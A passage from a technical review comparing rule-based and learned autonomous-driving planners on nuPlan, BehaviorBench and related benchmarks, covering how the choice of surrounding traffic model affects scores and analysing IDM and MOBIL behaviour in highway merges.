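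In reactive traffic, 7% of plain IDM's runs left the drivable area, compared with 0.5% for PDM-Closed. This is surprising because IDM only follows the centre line. The likely cause is that the controller drifts. PDM-Closed allows for this by simulating the controller and choosing among three parallel lines. If drift is the cause, as many as 6 of the 15 points between the two planners may come from better path tracking rather than better decisions about when to go or give way. Collisions account for much of the rest. The at-fault collision term averaged 89 out of 100 for IDM and 98 for PDM-Closed.

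### Results on Val14

Most published comparisons use Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Dauner and colleagues assembled it from 14 types of situation, with up to 100 examples of each. These are the main results:

| Planner | Kind | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation learning | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
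| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| CaRL, standard | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 93.8 |
| Best planner by Look | Hand-written | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Mosaic | Learned, with rules | 95.6 | 94.2 |

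In 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested learned planners against plain IDM, and PlanCNN was the best of those that lost to it. The same team won that year's nuPlan competition, ahead of 24 other teams. Their winning entry was an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a neural network to PDM-Closed, though accounts of the result often credit PDM-Closed itself. The network changes only the part of each trajectory more than two seconds ahead. The controller never uses that part, so the car drives exactly as it would under PDM-Closed.

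The network mattered because the competition averaged the two closed-loop scores with the open-loop score. PDM-Closed scores only 42 in open loop, so its Val14 results would have given it an average of about 76, well behind the runner-up's 87. PDM-Hybrid scores 84 in open loop and averaged 90 in the competition. The win is good evidence that PDM-Closed drives well, since the entry also had the highest closed-loop scores, but the ranking depended on the network, which had no effect on the driving.

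Imitation learning improved over the next two years. Diffusion Planner, which refines random noise step by step into a trajectory, came within about three points of PDM-Closed in log replay but was still more than nine points behind in reactive traffic.

CaRL closed most of that gap with reinforcement learning. Its standard reward at each step is the share of the route the planner completes, reduced for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run, so the planner gets no further reward. CaRL trained in a random mixture of log replay and IDM traffic, the two conditions the benchmark uses. This version beat every earlier learned planner that Jaeger and colleagues tested. It scored below PDM-Closed but was much faster, taking 14 milliseconds per decision against PDM-Closed's 104.

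To beat PDM-Closed, Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward to match nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 weighting and doubled the training to a billion steps. The score rose by about 2.5 points, which put their planner one point ahead in both kinds of traffic. That lead therefore depended on training for the benchmark's scoring criteria, on the extra training, or on both. The comparison is still reasonable, because PDM-Closed also scores its candidates with a near copy of the benchmark's formula. But Jaeger and colleagues advise against using the tuned reward in general. A parked car gets full marks for comfort, speed and time to collision, so a planner can learn to stay still. In early experiments, the reward also made driving worse in CARLA, another simulator.

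GIGAFLOW is a stronger result in one respect, because a planner that wins on an unfamiliar benchmark is less likely to have exploited its quirks. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports that a single policy scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic without learning from any of nuPlan's recordings. It learned from 1.6 billion km of self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars in a simulation. However, Jaeger and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW learns a range of driving styles, and that someone has to choose the right one when the policy is put to use.

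GIGAFLOW's code is not public, and later work suggests that its result is hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies fell short of GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, collected reward at traffic lights without driving properly, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

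The highest scores of 2026 come from combining hand-written and learned planners. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rules added. At each step, it rejects any trajectory predicted to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, scores the others with a formula modelled on nuPlan's, and follows the better one. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

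Val14 has little room left for telling the best planners apart. Mosaic leads PDM-Closed by two points in reactive traffic, mostly because it scored zero in fewer of the 1,118 scenarios (17, against 35 for PDM-Closed). Without those runs, Mosaic averages 95.6 and PDM-Closed 95.2. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 at-fault collisions that remained and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the run began in or just before a crash or because the recording contained objects that were not really there.

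Other recent planners have passed PDM-Closed, a three-year-old hand-written program, in only one setting or not at all. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) reports a score of 93.0 with log replay but 84.1 in reactive traffic. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) improves on Diffusion Planner by 4.7 points in reactive traffic but remains about five points behind PDM-Closed.

A planner's score can also rise while some aspect of its driving gets worse. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares two versions of a planner called Plan-R1, one trained by imitation and one trained further by reinforcement learning. The extra training raised the score and progress but also increased peak jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel as jolts.

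### Evidence that rules are a strong method

PDM-Closed may score high because hand-written rules are a good way to drive, or because its scoring closely copies the benchmark's. Look's lattice planner is the best evidence for the first explanation, because it scored 90 in both kinds of traffic with its own cost function, although Look tuned the weights to nuPlan.

Rules also improve learned planners in log replay, where IDM does not control the traffic. Adding a rule-based refinement step raised Diffusion Planner's log-replay score from about 90 to 94. Adding rules and a wider search for manoeuvres raised FlowDrive's from 91.2 to 94.8. In Mosaic, the hand-written PDM-Closed supplied the better trajectory in 29% of steps and FlowDrive\* in 19%, and the two tied in the rest.

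Look also tested planners in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, which provides more independent evidence. It took UniAD, a learned system that turns camera images into a trajectory, and replaced only its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. These received the same imperfect detections of other cars and no detailed map. Nine drove better than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The clearest gain was with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit in 13.

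Rules can therefore be useful without perfect information, and Look did no tuning on HUGSIM. The result is not evidence that rules beat learning in general, since seven of the sixteen planners did worse than UniAD's planner, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The best textbook planner also had no advantage against cars that steered at the ego vehicle.

In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues found that PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored 73 and CaRL scored 64. This is weaker support for hand-written planners than it looks, because PDM-Lite receives advance information about which kind of hazard will appear, which no car could have on a real road, and has special rules for some hazards. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4.

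### Evidence that the test is mostly lane-following

The other explanation for PDM-Closed's score is that Val14 mostly tests what PDM-Closed does well, which is following a lane at a sensible speed. The list of scenarios supports this. In 220 of the 1,118, the ego vehicle is following another vehicle, stopping behind one or standing in traffic, which are the situations IDM was written for. Another 296 begin with a turn or with driving straight on at traffic lights, but the map supplies a centre line through the junction, so the planner still only has to follow it and choose a speed. Only 70 scenarios (6%) are of the lane-changing type, and no type is specifically about merging or roundabouts.

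PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet in the tests by Le Large and colleagues it averaged 94.3 on those 70 scenarios. That is higher than both its average for the whole set and the 91.3 scored by FlowDrive\*, which can change lanes. The scoring formula has no term for reaching the correct lane. A car that stays in its lane can keep making progress along the route for 15 seconds, and it avoids the risk of a collision during a lane change. A good score in this category is therefore almost no evidence that a planner can change lanes.

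Dauner and colleagues trained a small network, PDM-Open, that received only the centre line and the car's own recent movement, with no information about other road users. It predicted the human's path better than any of the more elaborate learned planners they tested, with an open-loop score of 86. Most of the recorded driving must therefore have followed the centre line closely. PDM-Open's closed-loop scores were 54 in reactive traffic and 50 with log replay, which shows that a planner must still stay on the road and respond to others to do well in closed-loop tests.

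A harder selection called Test14-hard consists of the 20 scenarios of each type, out of 100 tried, on which PDM-Closed did worst. PDM-Closed falls to 65 there with log replay and 75 in reactive traffic, but any planner would score poorly on a test made of its own worst scenarios, so the drop is weak evidence against rule-based planners. Comparisons between other planners on Test14-hard are fairer, and they do not consistently favour learned ones. Look's lattice planner scored 75.3 with log replay and 79.3 in reactive traffic, while the learned Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 and 69.2.

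interPlan gives better evidence because its makers designed the scenes to be difficult for everyone. It consists of 80 modified nuPlan scenarios with hazards such as parked cars in the way, roadworks, jaywalkers and dense traffic, and the surrounding vehicles still use IDM. PDM-Closed drops from 92 on Val14 to about 42. It scores 9 when it has to overtake a parked vehicle and zero when there are crashed cars to avoid. But learned planners do no better on the whole. Diffusion Planner scores about 25, FlowDrive 37 and plain IDM 31. The test confirms that Val14 leaves out much of what makes driving hard, but it gives no reason to think that learned planners handle the missing parts better.

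The two explanations are compatible. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAH-Drive* that most driving consists of regular situations that simple rules describe well, while rare situations need a wider search for options. Their planner therefore switches between PDM-Closed and a learned method. One trigger for switching is a run of low scores from the learned planner, which typically means that the car is stuck behind another vehicle. On this view, a test full of lane-following fairly represents ordinary driving, and rules deserve their high score on it, but the test is a poor measure of how a planner handles a merge.

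SPDM extends PDM-Closed so that it can also move into other lanes, and its advantage over PDM-Closed depends heavily on the test. Distelzweig and colleagues report that SPDM scored 92.7 on Val14, only 0.6 points above PDM-Closed. On interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, SPDM scored 84.1 and PDM-Closed 61.6. The comparison uses only IDM traffic, and lane changes may not explain the whole difference because SPDM also has more candidates to choose from. SPDM's gain on Val14 was about a quarter of the gain from the changes that Jaeger and colleagues made to CaRL's reward and training.

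## When the surrounding traffic is also IDM

In nuPlan's reactive traffic, an IDM planner drives among cars that follow almost the same formula. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that these shared assumptions may give the planner "an unfair advantage". Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The surrounding cars obey IDM.
2. An IDM-based planner predicts such cars well, or at least its way of driving suits them.
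3. Its score therefore overstates how well it would drive among people.

If the argument is right, part of the evidence that hand-written planners beat learned ones comes from the test rather than the driving.

### How well the premises hold

The surrounding cars obey IDM in only half of nuPlan's closed-loop tests. In the other half they replay logged trajectories, and plain IDM still scores 75.6 on Val14, against 77.3 in IDM traffic. The results that Karnchanachari and colleagues published with their warning show a similarly small gain, from 73 to 76. IDM cars brake for whatever is in front of them, which helps a poor planner at least as much as an IDM planner. The simplest planner in those results, which drives straight ahead at constant speed and has nothing in common with IDM, gained more, rising from 32 to 37.

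Other results look more like an advantage for IDM-based planners. On Test14, another selection of nuPlan scenarios, *MDG* (2025) reports that plain IDM's score rises from 70 with log replay to 74 in IDM traffic and PDM-Closed's from 90 to 92, while the score of Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, falls from 89 to 83. But this pattern has another possible explanation. Replayed cars move as they did around a human driver, so a planner that imitates that driver fits in well among them, and Diffusion Planner may lose this benefit in IDM traffic. Comparing log replay with IDM traffic can't separate the two explanations.

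The claim about prediction is mostly wrong for nuPlan. Plain IDM predicts nothing, since it reacts to the current gap and closing speed, and PDM-Closed assumes that other cars will keep their current speed. The claim is right for the truck planner of Hoel and colleagues, which had access to the equations that controlled the surrounding traffic.

A constant-speed forecast might still match IDM traffic unusually well. When Distelzweig and colleagues developed their game-theoretic planner BIBeR, they compared such forecasts with those of LAformer, a learned predictor. The constant-speed forecasts were more accurate in IDM traffic and, by a smaller relative margin, among learned traffic agents. But the researchers measured the error only 0.1 seconds ahead, when a car braking at 3 m/s² is 1.5 cm from where constant speed would have put it. PDM-Closed forecasts four seconds ahead, where the same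 braking makes a difference of up to 24 m. Better forecasts may not raise the score anyway, since the planners drove no better when the researchers gave them perfect forecasts.

It is more plausible that IDM traffic suits a planner that follows its lane. IDM cars on nuPlan leave long gaps and never change lanes, so they never cut in. This helps a planner that can't handle cut-ins, but it helps any planner with that weakness, including many learned ones.

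If IDM-based planners have an advantage in IDM traffic, their scores should fall more than other planners' scores when the surrounding cars no longer use IDM. A drop in IDM's score alone would not establish this advantage, because the new traffic may be harder for every planner.

### Fourteen planners among SMART agents

Hagedorn and colleagues ran this test in October 2025 by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART, a neural network trained on nuPlan's training recordings. Every half-second, SMART uses the map and the last second of everyone's movement to select the most probable next half-second of movement for each car from a vocabulary of 1,024 options. Unlike nuPlan's IDM cars, SMART cars take account of vehicles in other lanes and can change lanes.

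The researchers tested 14 planners, counting the human's recorded drive as one. These are some of the results:

| Planner | Val14, IDM traffic | Val14, SMART traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
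| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| Human's recorded drive | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

When SMART cars replaced IDM traffic on Val14, the imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average, PDM-Closed lost 4 and plain IDM lost nothing. Under the circularity argument, plain IDM should have lost the most. Diffusion Planner's lead over plain IDM shrank from six points to one. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners benefit disproportionately from the large gaps and early yielding of IDM cars.

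Test14-hard gives some support to the argument. Plain IDM lost 7 points there, while the other twelve planners lost an average of 3.4. Hagedorn and colleagues go further and report that rule-based planners as a group deteriorate on hard scenes. But that group contains only IDM and PDM-Closed, and PDM-Closed lost less on the hard scenes than on Val14. Test14-hard also has only 280 scenarios. PDM-Hybrid, which should drive exactly like PDM-Closed, scored 72 there among SMART cars against PDM-Closed's 74, so a two-point difference may mean nothing.

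Plain IDM's average score on Val14 was unchanged, but its scores in some driving situations rose or fell considerably. Among SMART cars, it scored 12 points higher when passing pick-up and drop-off areas, 8 higher when starting a left turn and 7 higher when crossing a junction. It scored 16 lower near several vehicles and 12 lower when stopping behind another car.

The gains come from a weakness that IDM planners and IDM traffic share. Neither reacts to a vehicle until it is in their own lane, so neither makes room for the other at a junction. If one turns in just ahead of the other, the one behind brakes harder than it needs to, as IDM does after any cut-in, and the planner can lose comfort points. IDM traffic puts an IDM planner at a disadvantage in such scenes, because a SMART car might have waited or pulled out sooner.

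It is less clear that IDM explains the losses. When stopping behind another car, the other twelve planners also lost about 10 points on average, so SMART cars probably make this situation harder for planners in general. IDM was written for following a car, so any advantage from driving among IDM cars should be easiest to see in that category. Yet plain IDM gained 5 points there among SMART cars, while almost every other planner lost points. A single category is weak evidence, however, because PDM-Closed lost 14 points in this one and PDM-Hybrid lost only 4.

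### Why nuPlan-R gives the opposite result

A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with agents controlled by a diffusion model, the same kind of model as Diffusion Planner. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67 and plain IDM's from 62 to 57, while PlanTF's rose from 60 to 73 and Diffusion Planner's from 69 to 76. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple IDM traffic and that learned planners interact better than their old scores suggested.

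These results fit the circularity argument well, but they conflict with those of Hagedorn and colleagues, who found that most learned planners score lower without IDM traffic. The results differ even for the human's recorded drive. On ordinary scenes, its score rises from 76 to 94 when nuPlan-R replaces the IDM traffic, but falls from 80 to 76 when SMART cars replace it.

The likeliest explanation is how each study decides which cars react. Hagedorn and colleagues let SMART control all the vehicles around the ego vehicle. Peng and colleagues give each surrounding car an interaction score,

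I = w_d exp(−d/d₀) + w_v |v_rel|/max|v_rel| + w_h(1 − |cos Δθ|)

where d is the car's distance from the ego vehicle, d₀ a reference distance, v_rel the relative speed and Δθ the difference in heading. The three w's are weights. The k cars with the highest scores react, and all the others replay their recordings. The heading term is largest for a car crossing at a right angle and zero for one travelling in the same or the opposite direction. The speed term can favour an oncoming car on the far side of the road, which has a high relative speed but little reason to react.

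Peng and colleagues chose this design to save computing time and to keep the traffic close to real recordings. The resulting traffic may be so close to them that nuPlan-R behaves much like log replay. The table compares scores on Test14-hard in four kinds of traffic. The log-replay and SMART columns come from Distelzweig and colleagues' tests of BIBeR, and the other two come from Peng and colleagues.

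| Planner | Log replay | nuPlan-R | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |

Every planner's nuPlan-R score is within four points of its log-replay score. On Test14's ordinary scenes, the difference is within one point for IDM, PDM-Closed, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner.

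The recorded human drive supports the same conclusion. It can't adjust to the other cars, so it scores well only if they behave roughly as they did in the recording. With log replay on Val14 it scores 94, about the same as on nuPlan-R's ordinary scenes. Its lower score among SMART cars therefore doesn't show that those cars drive badly.

PlanTF's rise from 60 to 73 is therefore weak evidence that it interacts well, since it scores 70 when no car reacts to it. Most of the change that Peng and colleagues attribute to realistic interaction also appears without any interaction. The similar averages could still have different causes, because nuPlan-R's reactive cars do sometimes yield or steer around the ego vehicle.

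They also report a more informative measure, the share of runs in which every main component of the score, such as safety, comfort and progress, is above half marks. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed achieved this in 47% of runs and PlanTF in 67%, although both avoided outright failure in about 80%. PDM-Closed's runs more often had a serious weakness in one component that the average score didn't show.

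### Eight kinds of traffic

With only two kinds of traffic, it is hard to tell whether a planner is suited to one or badly suited to the other. BehaviorBench, the test suite introduced in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, uses eight:

- IDM, SMART and log replay.
- A policy trained by self-play with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.
- Aggressive, normal and cautious versions of a second PPO policy, which takes the weights of its reward as an input. The cautious version, for example, has a speed limit of 10 m/s and the aggressive one 45 m/s.
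- A mixture of those three styles.

The suite has 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 interactive ones, which the researchers selected for features such as crossing paths, short times to collision and nearby cars. The selection also favours scenes in which the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on lane alignment, lane centring and comfort. These are the averages out of 100 on the interactive scenes, with the combination of PDM-Closed and PPO in the last column:

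| Traffic | IDM | PDM-Closed | SMART | PPO | PDM-Closed with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| PPO | 20.6 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Log replay | 12.2 | 20.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Aggressive | 11.2 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Normal | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Cautious | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
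| Mixed | 7.8 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 44.9 |

Neither planner appeared to benefit from being tested in IDM traffic. The IDM planner did better among PPO cars than among IDM cars, and about as well among SMART cars as among IDM cars. PDM-Closed scored six points higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars.

The IDM planner scores low because it rarely reaches its goal. It can't change lanes, so it can't reach a goal in another lane, whatever traffic surrounds it. In IDM traffic, it reached its goal in 15.4% of the interactive scenes, caused a collision in only 1.7% and left the road in 1.1%. When it did reach its goal, it drove almost perfectly by the suite's standards, so its score is close to a count of arrivals.

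The very low score among cautious cars has a similar cause. BehaviorBench doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so a hesitant car has no signal to go. In one clip, a cautious car waited at a junction entrance for all three seconds while others crossed, although the recorded driver had gone straight in. An IDM planner behind such a car can only wait too. It reached its goal in 5.5% of these runs and caused more collisions, in 11.1%. The PPO planner, which drives more assertively, lost only five points between IDM and cautious traffic. The IDM planner's drop from 15.1 to 5.4 reflects a real weakness, its inability to get past an obstruction, but it isn't evidence that the planner's score in IDM traffic was inflated.

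On the random scenes, the IDM planner scored 55.4 among IDM cars and 52.9 among SMART cars, a loss of 2.5 points. The same change lowered the PPO planner's score by 1.3 points and the SMART planner's by 1.6. Any extra benefit the IDM planner gets from driving among IDM cars is therefore about one point, which is less than the typical variation between training runs of the PPO planner.

The three studies give little reason to think that IDM traffic inflates the scores of IDM-based planners more than those of others. The best evidence for such an advantage is plain IDM's extra loss of three or four points on the hard scenes with SMART cars, but the same experiment shows a disadvantage of about the same size on ordinary scenes. The evidence is much stronger for Hagedorn and colleagues' broader claim that IDM traffic makes nearly every planner look better than it is. That claim casts doubt on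 absolute scores more than on how IDM ranks against other planners.

### Learned planners overfit to their own traffic

The evidence that planners do better among copies of themselves is much stronger for learned planners. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the PPO planner caused a collision in 0.5% of runs when copies of itself drove the other cars, compared with 4.0% among IDM cars, 4.6% among SMART cars and 21.2% with log replay. Replayed cars never make room, so some of the increase with log replay would happen to any planner. The IDM planner's collision rate was similar in PPO traffic (1.5%) and IDM traffic (1.7%), so the PPO planner's eightfold difference between the two doesn't hold for planners in general.

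Self-play makes this kind of overfitting likely because all the cars learn together. If every copy learns to swerve right in a tight spot, swerving right becomes safe, and no copy ever meets a driver who does something else.

Training the PPO planner for longer did not steadily reduce its collision rate in IDM traffic. In tests of versions saved over 100 billion training steps, the rate stayed near zero in the planner's own traffic and about ten times higher in IDM traffic. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

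Planners trained by imitation have a version of the same problem. The SMART planner caused a collision in 4.3% of interactive runs when the surrounding cars also used SMART, 14.3% when they used IDM and 35.7% when they were cautious. It was trained on human driving, in which drivers usually set off again after yielding, and may well have acted as if the cautious cars would do the same.

Training in IDM traffic doesn't always cause severe overfitting. CaRL trained in a mixture of IDM traffic and log replay, yet it lost only three points when SMART controlled the other cars, and it still ranked first on both Val14 and Test14-hard. The mixture may have helped, since a habit that works only when other cars brake would have failed in half of its training. However, CaRL lost more than half its score in dense lane-change scenes, which Hagedorn and colleagues take as a sign that it depends on its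 training traffic.

One remedy is to vary the traffic during training. In *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out that training against one fixed behaviour can make a planner overfit to it. They randomised the rewards of the surrounding cars, so that a single network produced many driving styles, and trained the ego vehicle among them. The ego vehicle then coped well with unfamiliar drivers at a T-junction without signals. GIGAFLOW applies a similar idea to self-play on a far larger scale, which may explain why it did well on nuPlan without training in IDM traffic.

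Varying the traffic is just as useful in testing. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) keeps the Test14-hard scenes fixed and changes only how the other cars behave. They follow either a learned model of normal driving or a version in which up to two cars act against the ego vehicle. A planner that scores well only in the normal traffic probably relies on other cars cooperating.

### Whether learned traffic is better

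All these comparisons assume that learned agents behave more like real traffic than IDM does. Most measurements support that, although the size of the difference varies. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic on how closely its speeds, interactions and use of the road match recordings. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, cars taking random actions score 0.41 on this measure and the real recordings score 0.80. IDM scores 0.67 and SMART 0.74, so IDM covers about two thirds of the gap between random actions and real recordings, and SMART about 85%.

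That gap is much smaller than the gap in position error on nuPlan, where the distance from the recorded vehicles, averaged over eight seconds, was 9.6 m for IDM cars and 0.75 m for SMART cars. On BehaviorBench's Waymo scenes, with a smaller version of SMART, the errors were 7.4 m and 3.7 m. SMART was more accurate in both cases, but IDM's error was about thirteen times as large on nuPlan and only twice as large on the Waymo scenes, so the nuPlan ratio alone would be a poor summary.

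Peng and colleagues measured realism on Test14-hard, with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle. IDM cars kept longer times to collision than real cars, and the distribution of those times was about four times further from the recorded one than it was with nuPlan-R's agents. Their movements were also less varied. IDM cars seldom hit one another, but 2.3% of them collided with the ego vehicle, compared with 1.5% of nuPlan-R's agents. IDM traffic can therefore be both too cautious and too dangerous, because its cars leave long gaps in their own lane and do not react to anything outside it.

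Learned agents have their own faults, such as leaving the road. In Peng and colleagues' test, 4.8% of nuPlan-R's agents did so, whereas no IDM cars did. However, 4.4% of the recorded vehicles also counted as off-road, presumably because of driveways, car parks and errors in the map. The rate was 10.2% for a diffusion model that planned all its movements in advance. When SMART drove the ego vehicle in BehaviorBench, it left the road in 5 to 7% of runs in IDM traffic, compared with 1 to 3% for the IDM planner.

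How an agent is trained affects the mistakes it makes. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) reports that small errors accumulated in agents trained by simple imitation, while agents trained by reinforcement learning broke few rules but drove unlike people, for example by slowing down needlessly to avoid trouble. A learned agent may also fail to react to other vehicles. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) describes a scene where the learned traffic model VBD kept a car close to its recorded path and hit the automated car, while SMART responded more safely.

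IDM is also far easier to understand and adjust than learned agents. Raising its time gap by half a second adds 10 m to the desired gap at 20 m/s, and anyone can check a surprising reaction by putting the numbers into the formula. Learned agents are less predictable, even when their designers provide controls. BehaviorBench changed the reward weights of its "normal" agent one at a time. Halving the agent's speed limit reduced its average speed by 2.2 m/s, as intended, but also increased uncomfortable manoeuvres from 0.6 to 4.8 per run. A 98% cut in the weight for lane alignment had no clear effect.

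Tests in learned traffic can be circular too. SMART and the LAformer predictor inside BIBeR both learned from nuPlan's training recordings. In lane-change scenes, standard BIBeR scores seven points higher than SPDM when SMART controls the other cars, but three points lower when IDM does. Distelzweig and colleagues reasonably attribute the reversal to SMART's more human behaviour, which a learned predictor can anticipate. But because the predictor and SMART share training data, some of BIBeR's lead could come from shared errors about how people drive. Only a test with real drivers, or with traffic learned from different recordings, could separate these two explanations.

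## Merging: what the baselines can and cannot do

In most nuPlan scenarios, a planner can score well by staying in its lane. But a car on a ramp has to change lanes before its own lane ends, and in dense traffic there may be no gap until another driver makes one. Lin and Tian describe merging as asymmetric because the merging car has little space and time, and the driver on the main road may or may not yield.

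Who goes first in a merge depends on speed as well as position. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) uses data from people in a simplified merge. A car with a larger projected lead was more likely to go first, but for the same lead, a faster car was less likely to. These are only probabilities, so a merging car has to find out what the other driver will do, and IDM and MOBIL have no mechanism for that.

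### What IDM and MOBIL do on a ramp

On an empty ramp, plain IDM accelerates towards its desired speed and would drive off the end. The usual remedy is to place an imaginary stopped car where the ramp ends, but this makes IDM brake just when the car should be matching the speed of the main road. A "normal" driver at 20 m/s starts to slow down about 160 m before the end.

Neither IDM nor MOBIL chooses which gap to merge into. MOBIL only accepts or rejects the gap beside the car. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* describes MOBIL as covering mandatory lane changes as well as discretionary ones, but this is true only if the program represents the end of the ramp, which it can do by placing an imaginary stationary car there. The incentive to change lanes then grows as the merging car nears the end of the ramp, and the decision comes to depend almost entirely on the safety test.

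MOBIL also has no rule for abandoning a lane change halfway, and IDM followers do not react until the merging car is in their lane. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examined 51 scenarios from nuPlan's Val14 set in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Four were collisions at merges, which the researchers traced to IDM cars that ignore the next lane even when the two lanes are about to join.

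### When every gap is too small

Suppose a stream of 5 m cars with "normal" IDM values moves at a steady speed v, and the merging car has matched that speed. Every gap in the stream is the steady-following gap:

sₑ = (2 + 1.5v)/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

If the merging car pulls in and leaves the new follower a gap s, the follower's acceleration becomes

1.4[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − ((2 + 1.5v)/s)²]

With b_safe at 4 m/s², MOBIL requires this to be no lower than −4, which means

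s ≥ (2 + 1.5v)/√(3.86 − (v/v₀)⁴)

where 3.86 is 1 + 4/1.4. Well below the desired speed, (v/v₀)⁴ is almost zero, so the follower needs 1/√3.86, or about 0.51, of the original gap. The merging car has to fit into the other 0.49. It is 5 m long, so 0.49(2 + 1.5v) must be at least 5, and v must be at least about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

| Speed of the stream (m/s) | Gap between cars (m) | Gap the new follower needs (m) | Room left for a 5 m car (m) |
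|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 34.3 | 16.6 | 17.7 |

In slower traffic, MOBIL rejects every gap. Waiting doesn't help, because the gaps in a steady stream are all the same size.

The 5.5 m/s limit is generous, because at that speed the merging car would touch the car ahead. MOBIL's safety test allows this because it covers only the new follower. The incentive criterion would normally rule it out, but programs often drop that criterion for mandatory changes. If the program instead limits the merging car's own braking to 4 m/s², that car also needs 0.51 of the gap in front of it. At low speeds the two shares add up to more than the whole gap. The steady gap grows as traffic nears its desired speed, but it is too small until the stream reaches about 24.5 m/s (88 km/h).

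A merging car that is slower than the stream needs even more room. In a stream moving at 20 m/s, it can be at most about 4 m/s slower, even if it pulls in right behind the car ahead. An IDM car still doing 20 m/s with 100 m of ramp left brakes at about 2 m/s² for the imaginary car, so it uses up that margin in two seconds. If it stops at the end of the ramp, it is trapped, because a stopped car fits into no steady gap at any stream speed up to 115 km/h. With the stream at 10 m/s, for example, the new follower would need 24 m, and the gaps are only 17 m. Georgantas's simulated car, which waited about 40 seconds where its lane ended, merged only because its traffic was not perfectly steady.

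### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on the drivers' settings and the version of IDM. The speed below which MOBIL rejects every merge rises to about 11 m/s among "aggressive" drivers, because they keep shorter gaps, and falls to about 3 m/s among "timid" drivers. With the enhanced IDM, a follower at 5 m/s would brake at only about 2.3 m/s² with the merging car 2 m ahead, so the merge would pass the safety test and the car would not get stuck.

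Real traffic differs from the steady stream in ways that mostly help the merging car. Gaps vary, so a patient driver eventually gets a larger one. Real drivers also overreact less than plain IDM to a car that pulls in close ahead, which makes smaller gaps usable. Most importantly, drivers on the main road often yield, and one who slows slightly before the merge can open a gap in a few seconds. The derivation leaves this out because it assumes that nobody on the main road responds until the merging car has moved over.

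### Adding consent to IDM

*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extends IDM so that main-road drivers can yield to merging cars. In this cooperative IDM, or C-IDM, each main-road driver has a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The model estimates how long the main-road car and the merging car will each take to reach the merge point at their present speeds. If the merging car's time is less than c times the main-road car's, the main-road driver treats the merging car as the car ahead. Otherwise the driver follows ordinary IDM.

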